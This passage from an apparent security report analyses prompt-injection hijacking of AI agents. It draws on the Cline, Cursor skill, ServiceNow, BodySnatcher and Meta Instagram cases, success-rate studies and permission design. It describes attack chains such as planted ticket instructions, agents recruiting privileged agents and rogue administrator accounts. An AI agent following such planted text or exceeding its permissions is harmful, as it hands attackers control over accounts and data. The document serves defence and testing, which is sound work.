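Cline also made a mistake in its response that other companies could easily repeat. The researcher reported the weakness on January 1, got no useful answer, and published it on February 9. Cline removed the agent the same day and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. The attacker was still able to use that token eight days later, because switching off a hijacked agent does not revoke access already gained through it.

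### A deleted table and an innocent ticket

In August 2026 the security company Eve Security published a controlled demonstration in which a developer asked Cursor to carry out a harmless ticket from Linear, a tool for tracking software work. Cursor loaded a "skill", a file of reusable instructions, which the team used to standardise how agents read and close tickets. A few tool calls later, Cursor deleted a production database table of insurance claims.

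Migdal (2026), in *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket*, traces the deletion of the table to an instruction in the skill file. The ticket supplied only the task, so even perfect ticket screening would not have prevented the data loss. The agent already had access to the database through another connection, and nothing checked whether closing a ticket should involve deleting a table.

This would be action hijacking if an attacker had slipped that line into a shared skill, but a careless colleague could have caused the same result by accident. Migdal argues for treating skills like any other outside software that runs with production credentials, which seems right. However, the evidence is thin, because Eve Security designed the scenario, sells a product that would interrupt it, and doesn't report how often the agent followed the instruction. The demonstration did not depend on a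 flaw in Cursor or Linear, so neither vendor had anything specific to patch.

### Who writes, who reads next and what can they do?

TechSpective reports that Sternberg advises security leaders to map where agents operate, what data they touch and how much of it comes from outside. Snyk Labs' *What is the "Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click" vulnerability?* (2025) describes a similar search for paths that connect outside text, an agent that can act, and sensitive data. Both are good ways to find the first agent at risk. In the Cline and Seer cases, however, the worst damage came from whatever read the first agent's output, so a review also needs to cover what reads that output.

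For each ticket field and message channel, the owner can ask who is able to write to it, who or what reads it next, and what that reader can do. At the service desk, with some invented details, the answers might look like this:

| Field or channel | Who can write to it? | Who or what reads it next? | What can that reader do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket description, comments and attachments | Any employee, and outsiders by email | The agent | Use all eight tools |
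| Approval field | Technicians and the agent | Software that acts on approved tickets | Create accounts and assign roles |
| Reply to the requester | Technicians and the agent | The requester, who may be an outsider | Keep any data in the reply |
| Internal notes | Technicians and the agent | An administrator's AI assistant | Anything the administrator can do |
| Company chat | Every employee and the agent | 2,000 people, including twelve administrators | Approve a sign-in, open a link or pay an invoice |
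| The agent's skill files | Whoever maintains them | The agent | Use all eight tools |

A row needs attention if someone who can write there has less authority than the reader, as with the internal notes and in the ServiceNow case. The owner then checks who reads whatever that reader can write to, and continues along the chain. For example, an outsider's email becomes a ticket description, the agent reads it and marks the ticket as approved, and the approval software assigns a role. This can happen without the outsider having access to the approval field or the agent needing the role tool.

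This changes the earlier estimate, which put the damage from hijacking an agent that can only edit tickets at 100. If one hijacker in a thousand used the approval field to gain an administrator role and caused damage of 1,000,000, the average damage would rise to about 1,100. Blocking the agent from writing to that field would bring the average back to 100, and the agent could still update the rest of the ticket.

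## When a hijacked agent creates an administrator account

The chain in the last example, from an outsider's email to an administrator role, ends in the loss that the earlier estimate put at 1,000,000. An attacker can have the agent promote an existing account, but a new one is usually better for the attacker. The agent can set up a new administrator account with two calls that a service desk makes every day, so neither call looks odd by itself.

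### Why this is the worst single action

Switching off a hijacked agent stops most of what it does, because the attacker was working through the agent and had no access of their own. A new administrator account has its own password, which the attacker can use to sign in from anywhere. Revoking the agent's token doesn't disable the account, just as removing Cline's agent didn't disable the exposed publishing token. An account could easily outlast such a token, since many tokens expire automatically and most accounts stay open until someone closes them.

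An administrator can also create other administrators, change existing roles and relax security settings, so cleanup gets harder the longer the account exists. A company that finds the account within five minutes can delete it and read a short log. After a week, the attacker may have created a second account and given a role to an old, unused one, and deleting the first account leaves both in place. The company then has to review every change that any administrator made that week.

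The new account is also easy to miss among the others the agent creates. The example company's agent creates about five accounts a day, or 1,250 over 250 working days. If the daily number varies at random around five, six or more accounts will appear on about 38% of days with no attack. The new account is much easier to spot in the list of administrators, provided someone checks it. If each of the company's twelve administrators stays in the job for four years, the company appoints only about three a year, so a thirteenth name should worry anyone who sees it.

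A rogue administrator account ranks above other hijacked actions because whoever holds it can do those things too, without fooling the agent again. This is true even though some other actions, such as emailing out the payroll file, can do more immediate harm and are harder to undo. Suppose each hijack attempt has an independent one in ten chance of working, and an attacker wants five separate things done. If the attacker has to fool the agent for each one, the chance of succeeding all five times is one in 100,000. An attacker who tries once to make the agent create an administrator account has a one in ten chance of being able to do all five.

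The damage depends on what the account administers. An administrator of a ticketing platform controls that platform and the company's data there, and may also control who can sign in to other systems. The example company's agent works directly on the identity provider, so an administrator it created could probably get into every system that uses that provider for sign-in.

### A low-privileged user's ticket and an administrator's agents

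The two best-known demonstrations of this outcome both concern ServiceNow and come from Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, which sells monitoring for business software. They are easy to confuse because they appeared about two months apart and both ended with an attacker holding ServiceNow's admin role.

The Hacker News, a security news site, covered the first in November 2025. ServiceNow's AI agents, sold as Now Assist, can find each other, and an agent that cannot finish a task alone can pass part of it to another agent on the same team. AppOmni explains that, by default, ServiceNow put agents deployed to the same chat assistant on one team and made them visible to each other, often without the customer realising.

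Costello created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's, and planted instructions in one of that user's tickets. An administrator then ran a built-in agent meant only to categorize tickets. That agent could not change anything important, but it recruited a second built-in agent that could create and update records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello used more elaborate instructions to make an agent give the admin role to an account the attacker controlled.

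This is stored injection, in which someone plants text and a more privileged person later runs an agent over it. It worked because, by default, the agents ran with the rights of whoever started the conversation, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout. AppOmni does not report how many attempts failed, so the tests show that the attack is possible but give little indication of how often it would work.

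ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to describe the risk more clearly. Costello largely agreed about the facts, telling The Hacker News that "it isn't a bug in the AI" and that the behaviour followed from default settings. In a narrow sense ServiceNow was right, because every agent used permissions that the administrator really had and the customer could change every setting involved. But the vendor chooses the defaults for customers who never look at the settings, and clearer documentation does not reach those customers. Because ServiceNow considers the behaviour intended, no patch is coming, and customers have to protect themselves through their own configuration.

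The most important of those settings is supervised mode, in which an agent must ask the user before it runs a tool. AppOmni found that the attacks succeeded only when tools ran without this approval, and it recommends supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email. It also recommends separating agents by duty, so that one that reads tickets cannot recruit one that assigns roles. Another setting, which ServiceNow leaves off by default, makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does, including tools marked "supervised". Reviewing tools one at a time can therefore miss some that run without approval.

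### BodySnatcher, or an outsider with an administrator's name

The second disclosure, in January 2026, concerned CVE-2025-12420, a flaw that AppOmni named BodySnatcher. An attacker could exploit it from outside the company without an account.

ServiceNow has an older chatbot, Virtual Agent, that employees can use from programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. When a message arrives from outside, ServiceNow has to work out which employee sent it. AppOmni found two mistakes in the connections that ServiceNow added for AI agents. Every customer's system came with the same fixed credential for these connections, and anyone who presented it could impersonate an employee by giving that employee's email address. This bypassed the customer's sign-in page and its multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

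Costello judged the risk from those two mistakes by themselves to be "relatively minimal". At worst, an outsider could send a message to the human support staff in an employee's name, and could not see the reply. If an agent received the message instead, the same outsider could create an account, make it an administrator and sign in. The authentication flaw was the same in both situations, so the difference in damage came entirely from what the agent could do.

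That agent was one of the examples that ServiceNow included with its AI software, and its job was to manage records. In ServiceNow, a user account is a record, and so is the assignment of a role to a user. An agent that can create any kind of record can therefore create an administrator, even without a tool called "assign role". An owner who classified tools by name would probably group this one with "update ticket". Costello found that an agent could run as long as it was active and the user had the right permissions, even if nobody had deployed it to a suitable chat channel, which customers generally believed was necessary.

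The agent asked for confirmation before it created the account and again before it assigned the role, because its tool for creating records was in supervised mode. The impersonator was the person in the conversation, so they could approve both requests. AppOmni had recommended supervised mode as the main remedy for the first attack, but it did not stop this one because the approval step did not reliably verify who was approving.

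The two attacks call for different fixes. In the first, the administrator was genuine but the instructions came from a stranger, so a model that could perfectly separate its user's instructions from the text of a ticket would have stopped it. That model would not have stopped BodySnatcher, where the instructions came through the proper channel from someone the system had identified as an administrator, and following them was the correct response. Better authentication would have stopped BodySnatcher but not the first attack, in which everyone had signed in properly. Narrower agent permissions would have limited the damage in both.

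MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420*, the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, reflects this second half of the problem by listing the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". The Hacker News (2026) reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft gave the same score to EchoLeak, which let an attacker read a company's data but not change it, so the score is of little help to an owner deciding which of two agents to restrict first.

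AppOmni reported the flaw to ServiceNow on October 23, 2025. By October 30, ServiceNow had replaced the shared credentials, removed the example agent and written to its customers. This fixed the more serious flaw before the public heard about either case. According to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, the October update went to most of the systems that ServiceNow hosts, while customers who run the software themselves received a patch to install.

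ServiceNow told CyberScoop that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw before the fix, and an assessment in the catalogue entry by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none". There also seems to be no public report of a real attack using the November technique. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the records of a BodySnatcher-type attack would probably show a real administrator asking an agent for a new account, which is a routine request. Customers who were slow to install the patch would also have stayed exposed after October.

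*'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026) quotes Costello calling the flaw "the most severe AI-driven vulnerability uncovered to date". AppOmni sells a product meant to catch such problems, and the claim is about what an attacker could have done, since nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. Costello also said that nearly half of AppOmni's Fortune 100 customers used the affected applications, but the number of those customers is not given, and some of those using the applications may have had versions without the flaw.

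AppOmni warns against fixes that interrupt the attack at only one point. For example, requiring everyone to sign in through the company's identity provider would not necessarily have kept the new account out, because an attacker directing so powerful an agent could have had it relax the sign-in rules or open a way into the data that needed no account. AppOmni recommends requiring multi-factor authentication when the system links an outside identity to an employee, reviewing every agent before deployment, and removing unused agents. ServiceNow's console flags agents that have been idle for more than 90 days. Changing ServiceNow's account-linking setting is not enough to enforce multi-factor authentication, because a separate script has to carry out the check. If the script lacks that step, the setting provides no protection.

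### Account takeovers through Meta's support agent

A few months later, attackers used Meta's support agent to take over many thousands of real accounts. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced a test of the AI support assistant in December 2025, and an update to the page announced a wide release in March 2026. The assistant would "resolve account problems for you from start to finish", and its listed functions included resetting passwords.

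Before 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* broke the story on June 1, 2026, hackers had been circulating videos in which someone asks Meta's AI assistant to attach a new email address to another person's Instagram account. According to Krebs on Security (2026), an independent security journalist's site, the assistant then sent a code to the new address, and the code allowed a password reset. The attackers used the simplest way to hijack an action, which was to ask the assistant directly, so they did not need to hide instructions in a document.

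The hackers described the agent adding an address to the account, but Meta described the flaw slightly differently. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, says that people locked out of their accounts could ask the tool to email them a reset link. According to the letter, "a bug in a separate code path" meant that the system did not check whether the address they gave was the one on the account, so it sent a link to an address that was not. In both versions, the system did not verify that the person asking owned the account.

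Meta told the state of Maine that the attack had affected 20,225 people. Citing the same filing, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) reports that the takeovers began around April 17. The true number may be lower, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*. Meta counted accounts where the tool had reset the password, the owner had no second sign-in step, and an intruder had probably got in, but owners recovering their own accounts may have requested some of those resets. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) gives larger figures from internal Meta documents: about 34,000 accounts affected, 20,000 of them breached, and more than 3,500 whose usernames the attackers changed. The hackers claimed to have taken short usernames with a combined resale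 value of more than half a million dollars.

The most famous reported victim, and the least certain, is the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017. Early reports linked its takeover to this method. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the account but disputed that they had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

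Meta says that it discovered the problem on May 31, more than six weeks after the first takeovers. The attackers took an average of about 450 accounts a day, though probably not at a steady pace, because instructions began to spread widely on Telegram only on the last day. The owners could notice that they had lost their accounts, but 404 Media reports that they had no way to take the problem to a human, which may help explain the delay. A new administrator account at the example company would have no owner to complain, so the company might take even longer to discover it.

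#### Was the agent at fault?

Meta holds that the agent was not to blame. It wrote in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and its spokesperson Andy Stone told Isaac and Tan that some back-end checks had failed. This argument has considerable merit, because companies should use a database check rather than a language model's judgement to decide whether an address matches the one on file. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that it could carry through to a complete takeover in one go.

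But the design Meta describes in its defence is fragile. If the tool was working as intended when it passed on whatever address a stranger typed, then only a single check elsewhere prevented that stranger from using a chat message to take over someone else's account, and on at least one route nobody had made sure the check ran. The safest password-reset tool accepts no address and can only send a link to the one already on the account. That would not help people who have lost access to their old email, who are among those who most need account recovery. For them, a company needs some other proof of ownership. Meta had one available, an optional video selfie for verifying identity, which its December announcement mentions.

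Krebs on Security reports that Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, compared AI agents to human support staff, whom callers have long talked into handing over accounts. He thinks the agents are just as eager to help and just as easy to trick. That is plausible, although the attackers in this case do not seem to have needed much persuasion. The comparison is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a careful company gives its support staff software that blocks account changes until callers have proved who they are, rather than relying on staff to spot liars.

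#### Why a second sign-in step worked here

The attack failed against accounts with two-factor authentication, a form of multi-factor authentication with exactly two steps. The hackers said this, and Meta wrote in its letter that an intruder with a new password could sign in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security judged that even a code sent by text message, the weakest version offered, would probably have stopped the attack. This may explain some of the gap between the 34,000 affected accounts and the 20,000 breached ones, though Isaac and Tan do not give a reason for the gap.

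The second step worked because it did not depend on the agent. The agent could replace the password, but the owner's phone stayed linked to the account. At the example company, the same step would protect the twelve administrators from a hijacked password reset, provided that the agent cannot also reset it. It would do much less to stop an attacker from using a new administrator account. A new account has no phone linked to it, so in many systems the first person to sign in registers their own.

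#### What Meta changed

According to its letter, Meta disabled the tool on the day of the discovery, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the owners of affected accounts verify themselves before signing in again. It promised to repair the check before bringing the tool back and to review similar recovery processes on its other services. Internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw show that Meta agreed to "leave all products on" and stop only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords, which seems to be the tool in the letter.

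That decision makes sense if the bug really was confined to one route, and Meta had a benefit to weigh against the risk. It told Isaac and Tan that its support agents had increased the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in the previous year. The agents' contribution is doubtful, though, because Meta had already reported a 30% improvement in December 2025, when the support assistant was still in testing, and had listed the assistant alongside other changes such as better recognition of a user's usual device.

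### What each case needed

Each of the three attacks depended on several conditions at once, so removing any one of them would have stopped the attack in the form it took. Limiting the agent's permissions is a better defense than blocking a single step, because attackers can often find another way to do a blocked step, as AppOmni's warning about sign-in rules illustrates, while getting around a permission the agent lacks is much harder.

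The only condition common to all three cases is that the agent could change who controls an account. Removing that ability entirely would have defeated the purpose of Meta's tool. Most ServiceNow customers would have lost very little, since the agent in BodySnatcher was an example that came with the software whether they needed it or not. The example company wants its agent to create ordinary accounts and assign ordinary roles, and assigning all those roles by hand would take 62.5 hours a year by the earlier estimate. If the agent were barred only from assigning administrator roles, the manual work would take about nine minutes a year, for three appointments at three minutes each. The restriction would also have to cover password resets for existing administrators and any general-purpose tool that can write the same records.

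| Case | Condition the attack needed | Permission or check that would have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, November 2025 | Agents acted with an administrator's rights while reading a low-privileged user's text | A narrow identity for the agents, whoever starts them |
| ServiceNow, November 2025 | An agent that sorted tickets could recruit one that changed records | Separate teams for agents with different duties |
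| ServiceNow, November 2025 | An agent could assign the admin role | No permission to assign that role |
| ServiceNow, November 2025 | Tools ran without asking the user | Supervised mode for every tool that changes records or sends email |
| BodySnatcher | Every customer's system had the same credential | A different credential for each customer, replaced regularly |
| BodySnatcher | An email address was enough to pass as an employee | Multi-factor authentication when linking an outside identity to an employee |
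| BodySnatcher | An agent that nobody had deployed could still run | Deactivation of unused agents |
| BodySnatcher | The agent could create any kind of record, including accounts and role assignments | Permission to create only the kinds of record its job requires |
| BodySnatcher | The impersonator could approve the agent's actions | Approval by a second person who has signed in separately |
| Meta | The tool accepted any email address | A tool that can write only to the address on file |
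| Meta | The system did not compare the address with the account's records | A per-call check on the address before any link goes out |
| Meta | The agent could complete a recovery without other proof of ownership | Separate proof of identity for anyone who has lost the old address |
| Meta | The account had no second sign-in step | Two-factor authentication that the agent cannot reset |

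## Estimating how likely a hijack is

The earlier estimates of yearly loss used an assumed number of hijacks. To estimate that number, an owner needs to know how often someone plants instructions in text the agent reads, and how often the agent then takes the attacker's action. The second figure is the attack success rate, which large AI developers now publish when they release a model. These rates are easy to misread because two rates for the same model can differ more than thirtyfold depending on who wrote the attacks.

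### From 11% to 81% on one model

In January 2025, CAISI reported an experiment on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The experiment used AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, chat and banking software. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task reads a planted instruction to do something else.

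The best attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks tailored to the same model. They developed these attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, where they succeeded 81% of the time. The 11% rate therefore measured only how well the model resisted attacks that were already public. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking software, so a real attacker may not need to know much about a company's setup.

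CAISI also compared five things an attacker might want, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single try and 80% when the attacker had 25 tries, but the rate varied widely among the five. It was high for running a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer, and low for stealing a large amount of data. The owner of a service-desk agent should therefore ask how often attackers get it to assign a role, because an average that includes harmless emails is a poor guide to that.

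The model is now two years old and its rates are history, but the same kind of jump appears in figures from 2026.

### What 272,000 attempts showed

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public competition with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that every model was hijacked at least once and that more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack.

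Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on "single-turn" vulnerability. The participants knew exactly which action to aim for, and they could see the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, including which tools the agent had used. A stranger who emails the service desk normally knows none of this. "Single-turn" means that the attacker planted one text and the agent responded once, though it could make several tool calls. The competition therefore did not measure an attacker who sends one ticket, reads the reply and adjusts the next.

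The upper bound can understate the risk of action hijacking. If the agent created a rogue account and then mentioned it in the reply, the rules usually counted the attack as a failure, even though the account would still exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate, and the most robust models did so in 1 to 3%. The attempts include first drafts and attacks by beginners, so these rates probably understate what a skilled attacker could do with the same information.

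Agents that call business tools, the kind most like a service desk, were hijacked most often, in 4.82% of attempts. The rate was 3.13% for agents that operate a computer screen and 2.51% for coding agents.

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that uses a cheaper model for routine tickets therefore can't assume that model is safe just because nobody has attacked it, since attacks developed against the strongest model may also work on it.

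### Rates for newer models

Developers describe their safety tests in a system card, a document they publish alongside a new model. Several now use a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions. The benchmark tests each model against about 1,800 attacks that people wrote against other models. The table shows the chance that at least one attack works within a given number of tries, combining results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

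| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | not given | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | not given | 27.0% |

The two developers used slightly different sets of attacks. OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic tested the Claude models without its dedicated protections against prompt injection. Small differences between their models' results therefore mean little, though large ones still matter to a buyer. Anthropic reports that attacks on most other developers' models succeeded within 15 tries 24% to 53% of the time. Fable 5.1's rate over 15 tries was 0.0% on scenarios with business tools.

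These are good results against old attacks, but Anthropic warns in the same system card that a fixed set of attacks can create false confidence. For example, it tested coding agents against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. The test covered 40 scenarios, with 200 tries at each. An older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its tries against Opus 5. A newer version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. That fell to 18.21% with Anthropic's injection detectors switched on.

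Gray Swan trained both versions on the same 40 scenarios it then used for the test. No real attacker could do that, and Anthropic treats the result as a stress test. CAISI measured its new attacks on fresh tasks, so in that respect its jump from 11% to 81% was better evidence. Still, the second attacker hijacked Opus 5 about 34 times as often as an owner who read only the first Shade figure would have expected.

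The model a buyer chooses may not be the one that answers every request. When a safety filter on Fable 5.1 detects a possible cybersecurity request, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The newer Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its tries against Fable 5.1, and Opus 4.8 was the model answering in every successful case. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack, though the filter had let those requests through, so they may also have been easier to resist. A service-desk agent that runs commands on servers could well trigger such a filter.

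Published rates also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a replacement for Fable 5.1 on November 9. One release can change the rate substantially. In OpenAI's own tests, planted instructions worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of attempts, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and OpenAI puts the figure for Astra at 0.21%. TechRepublic notes that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in a working system.

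### How much depends on where the text arrives

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested an agent in conditions closer to ordinary use. They installed OpenClaw on a rented server and gave it working email, chat accounts, files, web access and a small cryptocurrency wallet, all of which they controlled. They planted instructions in 169 cases. The attacker's goals included forwarding a summary of the inbox, switching off the firewall and transferring money. Across five models, the attacks succeeded in 10.7% to 29.6% of cases.

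Every attack through group chat worked on every model. Attacks by email worked only 2% to 20% of the time, and the rate for local files ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.6 to 50% for GLM-5. Zhao and colleagues found the reason in OpenClaw's code. It labelled emails and files as the output of a tool, but it labelled messages from anyone in the group chat as coming from the user, so the model followed an attacker's messages as if they were the user's instructions.

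This one labelling decision accounts for most of the failures of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers hijacked it in 18 of the 169 cases, including all 15 in group chat. They succeeded in 3 of the other 154, or about 2%. An owner using that model would probably benefit more from correcting the label than from waiting for the next release. The equivalent check at a service desk is whether an outsider's comment on an employee's ticket reaches the model under the employee's name.

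The totals are rough because Zhao and colleagues ran each case only once per model. They also chose the mix of chat, email and file attacks, so the overall rate isn't a good estimate for a company whose agent reads mostly email. Attacks using links to code repositories usually succeeded, but that test had only four cases.

The gap between settings was even larger in an earlier Claude test. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

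### What repeated tries add up to

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If the tries were independent and each had the same chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The formula overestimates how often the older Shade succeeded against Opus 5. With *p* at 2.68% and *k* at 200, it gives 99.6%, so Shade should have succeeded at least once in practically all 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 27 and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other 13. The formula also overestimates success in VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6. At 17.8% a try, an attacker should have been 95% likely to succeed within 15 tries and almost certain to within 200, but the measured figure after 200 was 78.6%.

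The tries are not independent, because some combinations of task, text and tool are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose an attacker makes 100 tries at each of 100 companies' agents, and the average success rate is 1%. If every try has a 1% chance at every company, the attacker will hijack about 63 of the agents. If instead one company's agent is hijacked on every try and the other 99 never are, the attacker will hijack only that one, but on the first try. A company can't tell from the average whether its own agent is the vulnerable one.

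The published rate is also the wrong one to use once an attacker has found wording that works. Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% is roughly the chance that a participant's next attempt would work, and it is a poor guide to whether a proven attack will work on the next agent that reads it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models where they had first worked, the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Sending the same email to a thousand companies costs an attacker almost nothing.

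At 300 tickets a day, the example company's agent reads 75,000 tickets in 250 working days. Suppose one in 1,000 contains planted instructions, which makes 75 attempts a year. The expected number of hijacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate, whether or not the tries are independent:

| Average success rate | Expected hijacks a year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark) | 0.075, or one in about 13 years |
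| 0.4% (Opus 5 on the same benchmark) | 0.3, or one in about three years |
| 56.87% (Fable 5.1 against the newer Shade) | 43 |

Someone who finds a weak spot can reuse it, so a company is more likely to have a long quiet period and then several hijacks in a short time than to have hijacks spread fairly evenly over the years. This makes a year without a hijack weaker evidence of safety than it would be if each attempt were independent.

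### How many attempts to expect

The figure of 75 attempts a year is invented, and the incidents described earlier give little basis for a better estimate. Meta, for example, counted the probable break-ins but not the requests its support agent refused.

A company can partly estimate how likely a hijack is by searching last year's tickets for text that addresses an AI system or tells the reader to ignore its rules, and then reading the matches. This finds clumsy attempts but misses any that look like a normal request. The tickets also date from before the agent existed, when nobody had a reason to write such text. The company should therefore treat the first count as a minimum and repeat the search every month after it switches the agent on.

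### Testing one's own workflow

Published rates can help a company choose a model, but only a test of its own agent will find a mistake like the one in OpenClaw's chat labels. Testers need a copy of the system with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions, connected to test accounts. They then pair each dangerous action with each place where an outsider's text can arrive. At the service desk, pairing the four highest-ranked tools with five places (the ticket description, comments, attachments, pasted emails and web pages) gives 20 scenarios. Trying each scenario 15 times takes 300 runs, about as many as the agent handles in a day.

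Testers should count a hijack when the forbidden change appears in the identity provider or the cloud account, whatever the agent says in its reply. They should also include ordinary requests, since otherwise an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Someone who knows the system should write the attacks and be able to revise them after each failure. CAISI's practice of developing attacks on some tasks and testing them on others is worth copying because it shows whether an attack works beyond the case it was written for.

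If *n* independent hijack attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 attempts. But attempts within a scenario are not independent, so the cautious calculation uses the number of scenarios instead. If no attempt succeeds in any of the 20 scenarios, up to 14% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable, at the same confidence level.

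OpenAI ran much larger tests on Dots, its always-on personal agents. In one test, each of 100 runs delivered 500 emails to an agent, 166 of them attacks, and OpenAI counted no successes among the 16,600 attack emails. In a second test, an automated attacker rewrote a single email after each failure, and all 2,638 attempts failed. If the 16,600 emails were independent, the first test would support an upper limit of about 0.02% on the true success rate. If emails within a run tended to succeed or fail together, the 100 runs would support a limit of only about 3%.

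Human testers did find weaknesses in Dots. OpenAI changed the rules on when the agents must ask for confirmation, and says it is still working on known vulnerabilities. It also says the attacks were often hard to repeat and typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several channels. Those are reasonable grounds for releasing a product, but the testers' findings also show that an automated test with no successes can miss attacks that people find.

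The company should repeat its test whenever the model, the tools or the sources of text change. This includes changes the vendor makes, such as a new fallback model.

### Have models nearly solved the problem?

Strong evidence supports the optimistic view. In Anthropic's tests of agents that use a web browser without safeguards, the attack success rate was 3.70% for Opus 5, down from 31.5% for its predecessor. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models do too well on them. If most real attackers copy wording they found online, the best models will probably stop nearly all of them. That is a large improvement on 2024, but a company that still uses an old or cheap model doesn't get it.

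On the other side, Dziemian and colleagues argue that even a low rate is a meaningful risk when agents read thousands of outside texts a day, and they call for defences in the system around the model. On a stricter version of this view, no rate above zero is acceptable for an action the company can't undo.

That rule is too strict. Nobody can unsend an email, so the rule would bar the agent from replying to anyone. Companies also let human support staff reset passwords, even though callers sometimes fool them. The test should be whether hijacks are rare enough given the damage they could do, and whether anyone can show that they are.

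If each hijacked ticket edit costs 100, the company would lose 7,500 a year even if all 75 attempts succeeded. At a 0.1% success rate, it would lose 7.50. A robust model is therefore well worth having for editing tickets, and an error in the published success rate would not be a disaster.

For the role tool, however, assigning roles by hand is cheaper if hijacks happen more often than about once in 320 years, by the earlier estimate. At 75 attempts a year, letting the agent assign roles is cheaper only if fewer than about one attempt in 24,000 succeeds, or about 0.004%. Showing that by testing would take about 72,000 independent attempts without a success, more than four times the number of attack emails in OpenAI's test. A better attacker could then invalidate the result, as the newer Shade did with the 2.68% figure for Opus 5. Until someone can measure rates that low and trust them to last,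 the owner should assume a hijack will succeed when deciding whether the agent may assign administrator roles.

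## Limiting what the agent's identity is permitted to do

If a hijack succeeds, the loss depends on what the agent's identity can do. The company sets those standing permissions in the identity provider, the ticketing system and the cloud account. An attacker cannot loosen them by writing text in a ticket unless the agent is allowed to change permissions.

Instructions to the model are a poor substitute for limits on the agent's permissions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* that Amazon's cloud business AWS and the training institute SANS both regard such instructions as suggestions and recommend default-deny, under which an identity can do nothing until someone grants it a specific permission.

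Government guidance recommended much the same before agents existed. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, applies least privilege to people and to software acting for them, and lists separation of duties as its own control. David C's stricter rule for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Neither specifies which permissions a service desk should select. To choose them, the company has to decide whose authority the agent uses, give each agent its own identity, separate reading from acting, and then narrow the remaining permissions.

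### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent working on the finance manager's ticket could use its own authority, the manager's, or only the part that both of them have.

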